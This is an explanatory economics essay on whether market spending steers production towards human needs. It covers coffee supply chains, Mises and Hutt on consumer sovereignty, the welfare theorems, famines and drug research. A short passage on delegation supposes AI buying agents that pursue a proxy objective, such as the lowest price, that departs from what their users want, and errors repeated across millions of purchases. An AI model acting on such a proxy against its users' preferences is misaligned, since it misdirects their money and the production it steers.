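# Do markets serve human needs, and would they still if AI made the decisions?

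## The claim that spending steers production

Consumer sovereignty is the claim that consumers' purchases decide what an economy produces, and that consumers are the best judges of their own welfare. Economists use it to explain how a market economy can supply roughly what people want even though no one is in charge of making that happen. The usual account assumes that people choose what to buy, set prices and plan production. AI systems have begun to take over some of these decisions, which raises the question of how much of the claim depends on people making them.

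### From the café to the farm and back

When someone pays 6 Australian dollars for a cup of coffee in a Melbourne café, the café keeps most of the money or spends it nearby. *What makes up the price of a cup of coffee*, from the Australian trade magazine BeanScene, gives an approximate breakdown that adds up to $5 a cup: $1.50 for wages, $1.50 for rent and utilities, $1 for coffee and milk, 50 cents for equipment and 50 cents of profit. Out of the $1 for ingredients, the café pays a roaster, who pays an importer, who pays an exporter. The exporter's coffee comes from a farmer, who often sells through a local buyer or a cooperative.

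Estimates of the farmer's share differ by more than a factor of ten. *How much of your $6 coffee actually reaches the farmer?* (Needs, 2026) puts it at around 7 to 15 per cent, or as little as 40 cents of the $6. *The economics of coffee* (Sherwood News) reports a 2019 British study in which 10p of a £2.50 cup paid for coffee and only 1p, or 0.4 per cent, reached the grower. A rough check suggests that even 7 per cent is high for ordinary beans. A double espresso takes some 20 grams of unroasted coffee, which cost about 18 US cents when the world price passed US$4 a pound in March 2025 (Luna and Trottier-Michaud, *Coffee and Sustainability*, 2026). That is under 5 per cent of the price of the Melbourne cup, and exporters and traders take part of it. Growers of specialty beans can earn more. On any of these figures, though, most of what a customer pays for a coffee goes towards the barista's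 time and the shop's rent.

The money moves in a circuit with five links:

- *Purchasing power*: the money a person or organisation can spend. Without the $6, nothing further happens.
- *Choice*: the buyer picks coffee over tea, this café over the next one, or keeps the money.
- *Price*: what the café charges, and behind it what roasters and traders pay for beans. Prices tell sellers what buyers will pay and tell buyers what is scarce.
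- *Production decision*: the café hires or lays off staff, and the farmer plants, prunes or abandons trees, according to what they expect to earn.
- *Returned income*: wages, rent, profit and payments for beans reach households, which can then spend them.

In a recent coffee shortage, prices rose much less for consumers than on the world market. Bad weather in Viet Nam, Indonesia and Brazil cut supply, and the average world price rose 38.8 per cent in 2024, according to *Adverse climatic conditions drive coffee prices to highest level in years* (2025), from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). In December 2024 consumers were paying only 6.6 per cent more than a year earlier in the United States and 3.75 per cent more in the European Union. Part of the gap is due to delay. Daily Coffee News' *FAO Report Cites Climate as Driver of Price Volatility, Calls for Transparency* (2025)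 quotes FAO's preliminary estimate that a 1 per cent rise in the world price raises EU retail prices by 0.24 per cent after 19 months. The effect is probably weaker still in cafés, where wages and rent make up most of the bill. Coffee drinkers therefore hardly notice the shortage and have little reason to drink less because of it.

Production is also slow to respond to spending. Luna and Trottier-Michaud report that the value of coffee exports rose 87 per cent, from US$18.33 billion in 2019 to US$34.3 billion in 2024, while their volume stayed about the same. Output has since picked up. The World Bank's *Beverage prices retreat as supplies recover* (2026) projects a third straight year of growth, to 177.5 million bags in the 2025–26 season, and expects the price of arabica, the higher-quality bean, to fall 14 per cent in 2026. Higher prices do encourage planting, but Needs points out that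 new trees can take up to seven years to yield reliably, so better weather and more work on existing trees probably explain most of the recovery.

Growing coffee gives the average Ugandan coffee farmer almost no money to spend. In 2023 the farmer's net income from coffee was US$88 for the year, against an estimated living income (enough for a decent standard of living) of US$4,675, according to Luna and Trottier-Michaud. In Indonesia the average income of coffee-farming families was about half the living income. Luna and Trottier-Michaud blame these low incomes on rising costs, late payment and an uneven division of the price along the supply chain.

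### The dollar vote

Adam Smith supplied the premise in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), in a passage reprinted in Liberty Fund's *Adam Smith on consumption as the only end and purpose of production*. He wrote that consumption is "the sole end and purpose of all production" and thought this too obvious to need proof. He was attacking mercantilism, the trade policy of his day, which he believed almost constantly sacrificed the consumer's interest to the producer's. Smith was describing what production is for, not claiming that consumers control it, and his complaint implies that in the Britain of 1776 they often did not.

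Smith also explained why producers would respond to spending, using the example of a baker who bakes out of self-interest. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economist who wrote a free-market textbook, restates the argument for modern readers. A baker who makes tastier or cheaper bread earns more, and the neighbours eat better, but the baker doesn't need to care about them.

The comparison with voting came later. Desmarais-Tremblay traces it, in *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers' Sovereignty*, to the American economist Frank Fetter, who wrote in 1905 that the market is a democracy in which every penny carries a vote. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises used the idea in 1922 to argue against Sidney and Beatrice Webb, British socialists who held that under capitalism rich owners dominate everyone else. Textbooks later called it the "dollar vote".

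Mises set out the argument at length in his 1949 treatise *Human Action*, which the Mises Institute publishes online. He wrote that entrepreneurs steer the ship but the consumer is the captain. A business that makes what people do not want loses money, and if it continues, it fails and its owner loses control of the factory. Shopkeepers who must please customers will buy only from suppliers who help them do that cheaply, so customers also direct firms further up the supply chain that they have never heard of. In the same way, consumers determine what everyone earns, from film stars to cleaners. Mises thought the market was better than an election in one respect, because voters on the losing side get nothing, while the few people who buy poetry or bread for a special diet can still get what they want.

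An obvious objection is that richer people have more votes in the market. Mises granted this but argued that past votes justify the inequality, because in a pure market economy people become rich only by serving consumers well and stay rich only by continuing to do so. His argument requires that the initial distribution of wealth was fair and that actual markets resemble the pure one. Mises also allowed one exception to consumers' control of production, for monopolists, who can charge prices that infringe it.

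William Harold Hutt, an English economist who taught in Cape Town, named the idea "consumer sovereignty" in *Economists and the Public* (1936). Hutt wrote that consumers are sovereign as long as they have not delegated to political institutions, "for authoritarian use", the power they exercise by buying or refusing to buy. He meant this as an ideal for measuring economic systems, and he did not think existing markets met it. Fellner and Spash, who criticize the whole idea in *The Illusion of Consumer Sovereignty in Economic and Neoliberal Thought* (2014), note that Hutt wanted public education, progressive income taxes and heavy inheritance taxes so that consumers' votes would count more equally.

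Free-market economists also criticized the idea of consumers' sovereignty. Hutt had answered the charge that he ignored producers by saying that a producer who values an activity for its own sake is, to that extent, consuming. A musician who turns down well-paid advertising work to play jazz thus counts as a consumer of jazz-playing. Murray Rothbard, an American follower of Mises, objected in *The Concept of Consumers' Sovereignty* (Mises Institute) that consumers' sovereignty in this formal sense is true by definition. That seems right, because if every decision counts as consumption, no evidence could show that consumers had lost control. The claim has content only if "consumer" means someone who buys a finished good to use it.

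### Control is one claim, welfare another

The definition of consumer sovereignty combines two claims that people often treat as one. The first is that purchases determine what firms make. The second is that people buy what is good for them, or at least that nobody else is better placed to judge.

Hutt defended only the first. Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, finds that Hutt paid only passing attention to consumer welfare or market efficiency and cared mainly about who holds power in a free society. Hutt thought that habit and other people shape our tastes, and he disliked much of what the public bought. Desmarais-Tremblay quotes him on the "appalling taste of today", which he thought a liberal had to tolerate. His case rested on liberty and social peace, so it could hold even if shoppers choose badly.

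The mainstream economic case for markets requires more than the claim that spending steers production. Economists call an outcome Pareto efficient when nobody can become better off, judged by their own preferences, without someone else becoming worse off. Under certain conditions, competitive markets reach such outcomes. But this shows that markets serve people well only if purchases reveal preferences and preferences track people's interests. Fellner and Spash question both assumptions, and observe that an economist can see only the choice and has to infer the preference behind it.

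The argument that markets serve human needs assumes that buyers judge their own needs well and that their spending steers production. Either assumption can fail while the other holds, and *The Capitalist Alignment Problem* contains an example of each. In the Soviet Union of 1989, drivers found it hard to replace stolen windscreen wipers because planners had not arranged for enough spare blades. The drivers knew what they needed but had little control over what the factories made. The painkiller OxyContin is the reverse case. Purdue Pharma marketed the drug aggressively and played down the risk of addiction. Doctors prescribed it, pharmacies filled the prescriptions, and supply followed demand, while opioid overdoses killed hundreds of thousands of Americans over two decades.

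One reader replied to the essay that the market had not malfunctioned, because it gave consumers what they wanted, even though what they wanted was bad for them. This is a mostly fair description of the control half, but it leaves out that the seller helped create the demand by misleading people about the drug. Frederic Benham, a colleague of Hutt's circle at the London School of Economics, thought such influence harmless to sovereignty, since a monarch whose slaves cajole him is still the monarch. He may be right if sovereignty means control. But the welfare half relies on consumers to judge their own interests, and they judge them poorly when sellers have influenced them in this way.

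A *need* is what a person requires to live and do well, whether or not they can pay for it. A *preference* is a person's ranking of the options. *Willingness to pay* is the most they would pay for something, which depends on both how much they want it and how much money they have. *Welfare* is how well their life goes.

Suppose a lawyer who sleeps badly orders a second coffee at four in the afternoon. She prefers it to water and would pay $9 for it, but she needs sleep, and by midnight the coffee has lowered her welfare. Next door, a cleaner with asthma needs a $40 inhaler and prefers it to anything else in the pharmacy, but he has only $15 until Friday, so his willingness to pay is limited to $15. The café makes a sale and the pharmacy does not, so anyone who inferred needs from sales would be wrong about both people.

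### What delegation covers

Delegation here means letting an AI system make an economic decision for a person or a firm. It can happen at any step in the circuit. A shopper can let a buying agent, an AI system that chooses or completes purchases, choose the beans and pay for them. A seller can let a system decide what to say to each customer and when, which also affects what customers choose. A café chain can let a system set its prices, and a roaster can let one decide its orders and plan for new machines. At the ends of the circuit, an owner can let a system manage wealth, and in the extreme case the system might keep what it earns.

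People used helpers to buy things before AI. A broker finds a seller and carries out the trade, but the client usually decides what to buy and how much to spend. A recommendation list puts some products at the top and leaves the customer to choose. Both can mislead, because a broker may favour whatever pays commission and many people never scroll past the first few items on a list. Some older helpers make the decision themselves. A café owner chooses the beans for every customer who orders a flat white, and a doctor chooses the drug for a patient. Handing a choice to someone else is therefore not new, and it is not obviously a loss.

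Letting an AI agent do the shopping would not end consumer sovereignty as Hutt defined it. He worried about power delegated to the state, which can compel people, whereas a shopper can dismiss a buying agent as easily as a broker. The more likely problem is that the agent's purchases will not reflect what the shopper wants. An AI system pursues a proxy objective, the goal it works towards in practice, such as the lowest price or the highest star rating, and this may differ from its user's preferences. If enough shoppers use such agents, producers will earn more by suiting the proxy, so consumers' money will still steer production, but towards goods somewhat different from those they would have chosen themselves.

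Three differences from the older helpers seem large enough to matter. First, a buying agent can complete a purchase without anyone looking at the particular item. Second, one widely used model can repeat the same error in millions of purchases at once, while a broker with a bad habit misdirects the money of a few hundred clients. Third, AI replaces workers. *The Capitalist Alignment Problem* points out that businesses have had to act through people, whose consciences sometimes stopped them. OxyContin shows how weak that check can be, since many doctors, pharmacists and consultants went along. But those people also earned salaries and spent them. When software does the work, the fee goes to the software's owner, so spending becomes income for a different set of households.

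## How purchases become production

Spending on coffee reaches farmers slowly and through many intermediaries, so its effect on production is easier to see in a village that makes only two things.

### A village with two trades

A hundred people live in the village. Each can make one loaf of bread or one candle a day, and sells it for whatever buyers will pay. Fifty bake bread and fifty make candles. Together they spend $100 a day on each other's goods, half on bread and half on candles, so a loaf and a candle each cost $1. Every worker earns $1 a day, so the $100 the villagers spend comes back to them as income.

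Then their tastes shift, and the villagers put 70 per cent of their money into bread. On the first day nobody has changed trades yet, so the villagers pay $70 for 50 loaves and $30 for 50 candles. Bread rises to $1.40 and candles fall to 60 cents. A candle maker can now more than double her income by baking. Each one who switches adds a loaf to the market and removes a candle, which narrows the price gap.

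| Bakers | Candle makers | Price of a loaf | Price of a candle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 50 | $1.40 | $0.60 |
| 60 | 40 | $1.17 | $0.75 |
| 70 | 30 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 80 | 20 | $0.88 | $1.50 |

With 70 bakers and 30 candle makers, both trades pay $1 and nobody has a reason to switch. If ten too many people take up baking, as in the last row, candle making pays more and some of them go back to it.

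Both prices return to their original levels, although the village now makes a different mix of goods. In the long run, the price of a loaf depends on the work needed to make it. If the technology required two days of work per loaf instead of one, 70 people would still end up baking because villagers would spend the same amount on bread, but they would make 35 loaves a day and sell them at $2 each.

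Nobody in the village needs to know why bread has become popular. A candle maker only has to compare the prices of bread and candles. The economist Friedrich Hayek stressed this advantage of markets when he wrote about knowledge dispersed among many people. The result is much the same if the villagers work for wages. A bakery that pays $1 a day and sells loaves at $1.40 earns 40 cents on each and has reason to hire, while a candle workshop paying the same wage loses 40 cents on every candle.

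The same signal travels further up the supply chain. If a farmer, a miller and a baker shared the work on each loaf, part of the extra 40 cents would go to flour and grain, and people would move into milling and farming too. *A market is a neural network*, a forum post, compares this to backpropagation, a method for training neural networks that starts from the error in a network's final output and works backwards to find how much each internal part contributed to it. In a market, the post argues, money does a similar job as it passes from consumers back through firms to raw inputs. One commenter objected that a trained network can handle new inputs, whereas a market finds the right quantities only by trial and feedback. The author replied that markets do adapt to new conditions, but agreed that they are always learning on live data. The comparison seems good for showing which way information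 flows, but weaker as a claim about how clever a market is.

The village adjusts easily because people can change trades immediately, whereas coffee growers have to wait years for new trees. If candle makers needed years to learn baking, they would earn about 60 cents a day in the meantime, while bakers would earn $1.40.

### The first welfare theorem

The move from candles to bread is a response to spending, but in one sense it is also an improvement. While loaves cost $1.40 and candles 60 cents, every buyer would give up more than twice as much candle to get a little more bread. Yet the village can have another loaf by giving up a single candle, because a worker can make one or the other. Everyone could therefore gain if the village made more bread and fewer candles. Once both prices are $1, buyers would give up only as much candle for another loaf as the village has to give up to make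 it.

The first welfare theorem extends this to any number of people and goods: under a few conditions, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu each proved it in its modern form in 1951. In *Valuation equilibrium and Pareto optimum* (1954), Debreu described such an equilibrium as a state in which no consumer can do better without spending more and no producer can make a larger profit, and the proof uses little beyond these two properties.

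To put the theorem in symbols, let p be the list of prices and xᵢ the bundle of goods that person i has in equilibrium. That bundle costs p·xᵢ, the sum of each good's price times its quantity. Leisure counts as a good, since people buy it by giving up wages. The bundles add up to X. Now take another allocation, which gives each person a bundle zᵢ and adds up to Z. Write zᵢ ≻ᵢ xᵢ when person i prefers zᵢ to xᵢ. The theorem is that if the economy can produce Z, then zᵢ ≻ᵢ xᵢ cannot be true of everyone.

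*The Efficiency Theorems and Market Failure* (Hammond, 1997) gives a proof by contradiction. With leisure treated as above, the proof starts by supposing that the economy could produce Z and that everyone would prefer it.

1. Each person prefers zᵢ but did not buy it, so it must have cost more than she could afford: p·zᵢ > p·xᵢ.
2. Adding up over everyone gives p·Z > p·X. The alternative costs more than the whole population's income.
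3. Firms chose the most profitable plans available at prices p, so nothing else that the economy could have produced is worth more than X: p·Z ≤ p·X.

Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other, so the economy cannot produce Z after all.

In the village, each person has $1 and buys 0.7 of a loaf and 0.3 of a candle. Any bundle they would like better costs more than $1, or they would have bought it. A hundred such bundles would cost more than $100. But a hundred workers make only a hundred items a day, worth $100 at $1 each, so the village can't produce a better bundle for everyone.

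### What each step needs

The theorem assumes that buyers choose what they themselves most prefer, always want more of something, take prices as given, and can trade everything that matters to them.

Step 1 depends on the first of these. If a villager overlooks an affordable bundle that she would like better, a better bundle need not cost more than the one she bought, and the proof fails at this step. It would fail at the same step if an AI system did her shopping and misread what she wanted.

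A version of the result holds for people who don't have stable preferences to maximise. Sugden (2017), in *Characterising competitive equilibrium in terms of opportunity*, studies an economy in which people exchange goods, and judges it by the opportunities it gives them. He shows that if each good has a single price and markets clear, the outcome meets what he calls the Strong Opportunity Criterion, which is analogous to a standard test in economics, that no group could do better for all its members by trading only among themselves. The result supports markets on grounds close to Hutt's, since it concerns what people are free to do, but it doesn't guarantee that a confused buyer ends up with something good for her.

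Wanting more of something matters because Pareto efficiency requires more than the three steps show. They rule out alternatives that make *everyone* better off, but not those that help one person while leaving the others exactly as well off. Step 1 must therefore also show that any bundle a person likes just as much as her own costs at least as much. If one cost less, she could buy it, spend the money left over on a little more of something, and end up better off, so her own bundle would not have been the best she could afford. This argument works only if there is always some small change to her bundle that she would prefer, a condition economists call local non-satiation.

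Hammond gives an example of what can go wrong without it. Two people have ten loaves between them and no other goods. One has eight and would not notice losing one, while the other has two and always wants more. They will not trade, because the second person has only loaves to offer. The outcome is a competitive equilibrium, yet moving one loaf from the first person to the second would help the second without making the first worse off.

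Steps 1 and 3 both need people and firms to take prices as given, and monopoly makes step 3 fail. Suppose one firm buys every bakery in the village. The villagers spend $70 on bread whatever the price, so the firm takes in $70 whether it bakes 70 loaves or 35, and it saves on wages by baking fewer. At 35 loaves, bread costs $2. The other 65 people make candles, which now sell for about 46 cents. Moving one of them into baking would replace a 46-cent candle with a $2 loaf. So the village no longer meets step 3's requirement that it make the most valuable output it can at market prices.

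Step 1 also depends on people being able to trade everything that matters to them. Suppose candles fill the village with smoke. Everyone might prefer five more loaves, five fewer candles and cleaner air. At market prices that alternative still costs $100, because air has no price. No villager can buy it on her own, since the smoke comes from other people's candles. So an alternative can be better for everyone without costing more.

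Hammond shows that the theorem can still hold if people trade the smoke as well. Each villager would have her own price for the shared air, equal to what slightly less smoke is worth to her. A candle maker would pay the sum of these prices for the right to pollute. If the smoke from one candle did 0.2 cents' worth of harm to each of the hundred villagers, the charge would be 20 cents a candle. Setting the right charge requires knowing how much the smoke harms each villager, and villagers have little reason to report that honestly. Hammond's list also separates goods by date, place and circumstance, so a loaf delivered next winter if the harvest fails is a different good from a loaf today and needs its own market.

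The addition in step 2 works only if the totals are finite. Hammond notes that in models where generations follow one another forever, and there are therefore infinitely many people and goods, a competitive outcome can leave room to make everyone better off.

The theorem does not require people to be alike, to be equally rich, or to have acquired their wealth fairly. It does assume that the economy has reached an equilibrium. The villagers reached one by changing trades, but the proof does not show that a real economy would.

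### The second welfare theorem

The villagers who spend $70 on bread need not have identical tastes. Suppose that 50 bread lovers spend 90 cents of every dollar on bread, while the other 50 villagers split their money evenly between bread and candles. With $1 each, the two groups spend $45 and $25 on bread, for the same $70 total. If 40 cents a day is transferred from each bread lover to one of the others, spending on bread falls to $62, and production settles at 62 loaves and 38 candles. If the 40 cents goes the other way, production settles at 78 loaves and 22 candles. Nobody's tastes or skills have changed. All three outcomes are efficient, and the first theorem gives no reason to prefer one over another.

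The second welfare theorem concerns this choice. Under the theorem, any Pareto efficient allocation can be a competitive equilibrium if wealth is distributed suitably beforehand. In symbols, for any efficient allocation x₁, …, xₙ there are prices p and incomes m₁, …, mₙ at which each person i, with mᵢ to spend, chooses xᵢ, and each firm maximises its profit by doing its part in producing the total. A village council that favours the outcome with 62 loaves can transfer the 40 cents and leave the rest, including people's occupations and the price of candles, to the market.

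The proof derives the prices from two sets of totals. The first contains every total the village could produce, and the second contains every total that would allow everyone to be better off than in the chosen allocation. Because that allocation is efficient, no total is in both sets. If both sets are convex, meaning that a blend of any two members of a set also belongs to it, then a straight line fits between them (or a flat surface, when there are more than two goods). The slope of the line gives the prices. In the village, loaves and candles add up to 100 everywhere on the line, so one loaf trades for one candle.

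Convexity is a much stronger requirement than anything in the first theorem, and fixed costs violate it. Suppose the village's only oven takes ten people a day to heat, however much it bakes. Another 60 people make 60 loaves. An extra loaf takes one more day of work, so the efficient price is a day's wage, $1. At that price the bakery takes in $60 and pays $70 in wages, so its most profitable plan is to close. In a similar case from Hammond, the plan consumers would like most loses the producer money. He adds that the same distribution of wealth may allow several equilibria, so an economy with the right distribution could still settle in the wrong one.

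People have drawn opposite lessons from the second theorem. It weakens one common argument against redistribution, that markets are efficient, because they are just as efficient after a transfer as before it. It also supports the argument that a government wanting to help the poor should give them money and not interfere with prices. Both arguments depend on the transfers being lump sums, whose amounts do not depend on anything the person does. Real taxes mostly depend on what people earn, own or spend. A tax on wages breaks the proof of the first theorem because workers decide how much to work based on pay after tax, while firms decide how many people to hire based on pay before tax, so Steps 1 and 3 use different prices. A true lump sum is hard to arrange because the government has to base it on something people cannot change or hide. If the council charged villagers 40 cents for liking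 bread, most would avoid the charge by hiding that they like it.

The theorem seems more useful for showing that efficiency and fairness are separate questions than for deciding what a government should do. Because lump-sum transfers are hard to arrange, redistribution usually reduces efficiency somewhat, though that does not make every price control a better idea. Someone has to judge whether the redistribution is worth the lost efficiency.

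### What efficiency leaves out

An inefficient outcome is wasteful because somebody could gain at nobody's expense. Hammond treats efficiency as necessary for an acceptable outcome, but not sufficient. One of his examples is a dictator who consumes everything except what keeps his slaves alive. This arrangement is Pareto efficient if no slave can gain without someone else losing and the dictator cannot gain at all.

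Even a move towards an efficient outcome can hurt people. In the version of the village where everyone spends 70 per cent on bread, a baker earning $1.40 a day during the shortage could buy 0.7 of a loaf and 0.7 of a candle, while a candle maker earning 60 cents could buy 0.3 of each. After the move, everyone gets 0.7 of a loaf and 0.3 of a candle a day, so the candle makers gain and the original bakers lose. The candle makers gain enough to compensate the bakers. If each original candle maker paid an original baker 30 cents a day, everyone would be better off than in the shortage. But the people who were poorer during the shortage would be paying those who were richer, because the Pareto test requires that the bakers end up no worse off than they were with their windfall.

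Most real policies also have losers, and the Pareto test cannot rank outcomes when some people gain and others lose. Arrow (1950), in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, reports that the economists Abram Bergson, Oskar Lange and Paul Samuelson had all argued on similar grounds that the test cannot guide social policy, because something further has to settle how goods should be divided.

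Efficiency also depends on the preferences people happen to have. The proof applies whatever the reason tastes shifted towards bread, so 70 loaves and 30 candles would be efficient whether the villagers had discovered a better recipe or a baker had spread a rumour that candles cause blindness. *A market is a neural network* notes that since the Industrial Revolution markets have supplied tobacco and opium as well as food and clothing, because people would pay for all of them. Hammond calls it an ethical value judgement to treat consumers' preferences as the measure of their welfare. He notes that many ethical theorists think people should nearly always get what they want, partly because they often know best what is good for them and partly because freedom has value in itself. But he warns against taking this for granted, and points out that most governments depart from it when they restrict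 narcotics and make children attend school.

Wealth matters most when it determines who lives. Standard theory assumes that everyone could survive without trading, so this issue doesn't arise. The simpler of the two theorems in Arrow and Debreu's 1954 proof that competitive equilibria exist makes a related assumption, that each person starts with some of every good. In *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival* (1993), Coles and Hammond drop the survival assumption and ask what a perfectly competitive market does without it.

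The main example is a farming economy, illustrated here with round numbers. A hundred farmers share a district with 150 plots of land. One plot and one shift of work produce one sack of grain. Each farmer needs one sack to survive and can work two shifts. Sixty farmers own two and a half plots each, and the other forty own none. The district can grow 150 sacks, 50 more than it needs to keep everyone alive.

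The land provides only 150 shifts of work, enough for 75 people. A landless worker has to earn a sack from two shifts to survive, so those who depend on the wage will starve if it falls below half a sack a shift. At that wage, the sixty owners work their two shifts each and also collect rent, which gives them 2.25 sacks each. Fifteen of the landless find work and earn exactly one sack each, while the other 25 find no work and starve.

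This outcome is Pareto efficient. Land limits the harvest to 150 sacks, so any grain for the starving has to come from somebody who would rather eat it. The example has no monopoly, pollution or mistaken buyers. Coles and Hammond quote the economist Amartya Sen's observation that a society can be Pareto optimal if nobody can relieve the misery of the poor "without cutting into the ecstasy of the affluent". They argue against economists who see starvation as a sign that markets have broken down. If that were always so, making markets more competitive would be a remedy, but the markets in the example are already perfectly competitive.

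Changing who owns what does help, as the second theorem would suggest. If the district divides the land equally, each farmer has a plot and a half, grows 1.5 sacks and survives. A two-thirds tax on rents also works. With everyone alive, labour is so plentiful that the wage drops to zero and rent rises to a full sack per plot. The tax then raises 100 sacks, one for each person, and the owners still end up with about 1.8 sacks each.

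A food subsidy paid for by taxes on rents and wages saves nobody from starvation. It raises the price growers receive, but the increase passes into rents and wages, and the taxes take it back. Consumers pay the same price for grain as before. Coles and Hammond acknowledge that the subsidy's complete failure depends on the fixed recipe of one plot and one shift per sack. If farmers could grow more grain on the same land by using more labour, the subsidy and the taxes could change how much work there was.

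## Where spending and need already part

The 25 farmers who starve in Coles and Hammond's model need grain as much as anyone in the district, but nobody will hire them, so they have nothing to pay with. A milder version of this happens whenever people with different incomes bid for the same goods.

### Needs weighted by income

Suppose a dose of medicine would do two patients the same amount of good, and each would give up a tenth of a year's income for it. One earns $1,000 a year and would pay $100, while the other earns $100,000 and would pay $10,000. If a dose costs $500 to make and sells at cost, only the richer patient gets one.

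How far bids depart from needs depends on how much more a dollar matters to a poor person than to a rich one. A common assumption is that a dollar's value is inversely proportional to income, so that $1 means as much to the poorer patient as $100 does to the richer one. On that assumption, someone with income y who gets a small benefit b from a good will pay about b × y for it. If the richer patient values a painkiller at 0.01 per cent of income, or $10, and it does the poorer patient fifty times as much good, the poorer patient will still bid only $5.

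The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation can show whether one person gains more from a good than another. If so, the bids don't show whether the medicine went to the right patient, so his argument doesn't support the claim that markets serve the greatest need.

Inequality in consumer spending within one country is surprisingly hard to measure. In 2025 many news stories claimed, based on Moody's Analytics estimates, that the top tenth of Americans by income accounted for nearly half of consumer spending. Moody's has since corrected its method for taxes and now puts the share at 45.8 per cent for 2025 (Advisor Perspectives, 2026). The US government's annual household survey puts it at 22.9 per cent for 2024. A prototype series from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) combines that survey with the national accounts. *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?* (Horwich,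 2026) reports that the share in this series was 25.7 per cent in 2023, slightly below the 26.3 per cent of 2000.

Moody's estimates each group's income and saving and treats the difference as spending. According to Hindustan Times' *Would America be in recession without the super-rich?*, the weak step is assuming that each group buys new assets in proportion to what it already owns. If the top tenth held 70 per cent of shares in 2022, Moody's credits it with 70 per cent of the shares households have bought since. The survey probably errs in the other direction, because the richest households are the most reluctant to answer it.

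Antoine Levy, an economist at Berkeley, argues that the top tenth's share of spending must be lower than its share of income, because people with high incomes save a larger part of what they get. Most estimates put that income share at 30 to 37 per cent after taxes and benefits. His argument seems hard to refute, and it suggests that the true share of spending is between a quarter and a third. The average household in the top tenth would then spend three to four and a half times as much as the average household in the rest of the population, compared with nearly eight times as much on Moody's figure.

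The trend is also in dispute. Mark Zandi, the chief economist at Moody's, told Bloomberg (republished by Advisor Perspectives) that he is more confident that the top group's share has risen than he is about its level. In his latest update, reported in June by Fortune (2026), he estimates that spending by the bottom 80 per cent has grown by 4.5 per cent since the pandemic, barely ahead of inflation at 3.9 per cent. But the update relies on the same method, and the prototype series shows almost no change in more than twenty years.

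The gaps are much larger between countries. The average Ugandan coffee farmer can hardly bid for anything an American household also wants.

### Famines with food for sale

*Poverty and Famines* (Sen, 1981) provides the best-known evidence that purchasing power can decide who lives. It explains famine in terms of entitlements, meaning everything people can legally obtain by trading what they own, working, producing something or claiming benefits from the state. If a barber's customers stop coming and he finds no other work or support, he can starve even though the food supply hasn't changed.

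Sen's main case is the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed about three million people. The official inquiry blamed a serious shortage of rice. Using the inquiry's data, Sen found that the rice supply in 1943 was only about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years, and 13 per cent above that of 1941, when there was no famine. After he allowed for wheat imports and population growth, food per head was still about 9 per cent higher than in 1941. But the wholesale price of rice in Calcutta rose from about 14 rupees a maund (37 kilograms) in December 1942 to 37 rupees the following August. Subsidised food schemes protected more than a million workers in the city and their families, but not rural labourers, whose wages did not keep up with prices.

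Ó Gráda (2010), in *'Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency'*, argues that Bengal really was short of food. Officials at the time insisted that merchants were hoarding rice, but two large searches in the summer of 1943 found very little. Of 622 prosecutions for hoarding and profiteering that July, only 43 concerned rice. Ó Gráda puts most of the blame on the war cabinet in London, which refused to divert enough ships to cover a shortfall that Bengal could have managed in peacetime.

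This weakens Sen's claim about Bengal's food supply more than his general approach. Harvests fell most in the west of the province, yet nearly two-thirds of the extra deaths were in the east, and Ó Gráda himself counts this in favour of looking at entitlements. His evidence also supports the case for markets. Neighbouring provinces restricted food exports, and the army's fear of invasion led officials to seize boats that could have carried rice. In early June 1943, rice cost 30.5 rupees a maund in one Bengali market and 6.25 in Larkana, in Sind province. Free trade would have narrowed that gap, and cheaper rice would have saved some of the people who could not afford it at 30 rupees.

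Sen's case is stronger for Bangladesh in 1974, when more food was available per head than in any other year from 1971 to 1975. That summer's floods ruined rice seedlings that were not due for harvest until winter. The floods therefore did not reduce the food on hand, but they immediately ended much of the planting work. Rice prices were already rising before the floods and then rose faster. Between June and October, the amount of rice that a day's wage could buy fell by 58 per cent in the districts of Rangpur and Sylhet and by 70 per cent in Mymensingh. These were the three worst-hit districts, yet each had more food per head than the year before. This pattern is the reverse of what a simple lack of food would produce, although annual totals could hide a shortage in particular months.

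The Bangladeshi government had little grain to give away. The United States was threatening to cut off food aid unless Bangladesh stopped selling jute to Cuba. By the time Bangladesh gave in and the shipments resumed, the famine was largely over.

Food can even leave a starving region. Sen cites the large shipments of food from Ireland to England during the famine of the 1840s. Traders could get a better price where people had money, so this could happen without cruelty or collusion.

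### Which medicines companies develop

Purchasing power also influences which products exist. This is hard to test by comparing sales with innovation, because a good new drug creates its own market. Acemoglu and Linn, in *Market Size in Innovation*, instead used the ageing of America's baby boomers, which changed the number of likely patients for reasons unrelated to science. As the boomers grew older, fewer new drugs appeared in categories that mostly served the young, and more in those for the middle-aged.

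A 1 per cent increase in a drug category's potential market led to 6 per cent more new drugs. Many of these were generic copies, but new non-generic drugs also rose by about 4 per cent, and drugs with entirely new active ingredients by 4 to 6 per cent. These effects look implausibly large, partly because Acemoglu and Linn measured the *potential* market, using only the number and incomes of people at each age. In other data, a 1 per cent rise in the potential market went with a rise of about 4 per cent in actual sales, so innovation may simply grow in proportion to sales. A later worldwide estimate, in *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation*, is far smaller, with a 10 per cent larger market bringing 2.5 per cent more new treatments. It seems well established that larger markets bring more new drugs, but not how many more.

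Acemoglu and Linn's model shows what this means for poor patients. In simplified form, the rate at which new drugs for a disease appear is

n = aY − r, or zero if that is negative.

*Y* is the total income of the people who need the drug, *r* is the interest rate, and *a* combines the productivity of research, the share of income that patients spend on the drug and the seller's profit margin. The number of patients matters only through its effect on *Y*, so a million patients earning $50,000 each attract as much research as 50 million earning $1,000 each. If *Y* is small enough, companies do no research on the disease.

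Malaria is the standard example. Acemoglu and Linn cite the economist Michael Kremer's argument that it gets too little research because its victims can't pay much. Trouiller and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2002 that only 16 of the 1,393 new drugs that reached the market between 1975 and 1999 were for tropical diseases or tuberculosis. Research funding for neglected diseases has grown since then, and the annual G-FINDER survey put it at about $4 billion a year in the early 2020s, mostly from governments and charities. By comparison, drug companies spend more than $200 billion a year on research in total.

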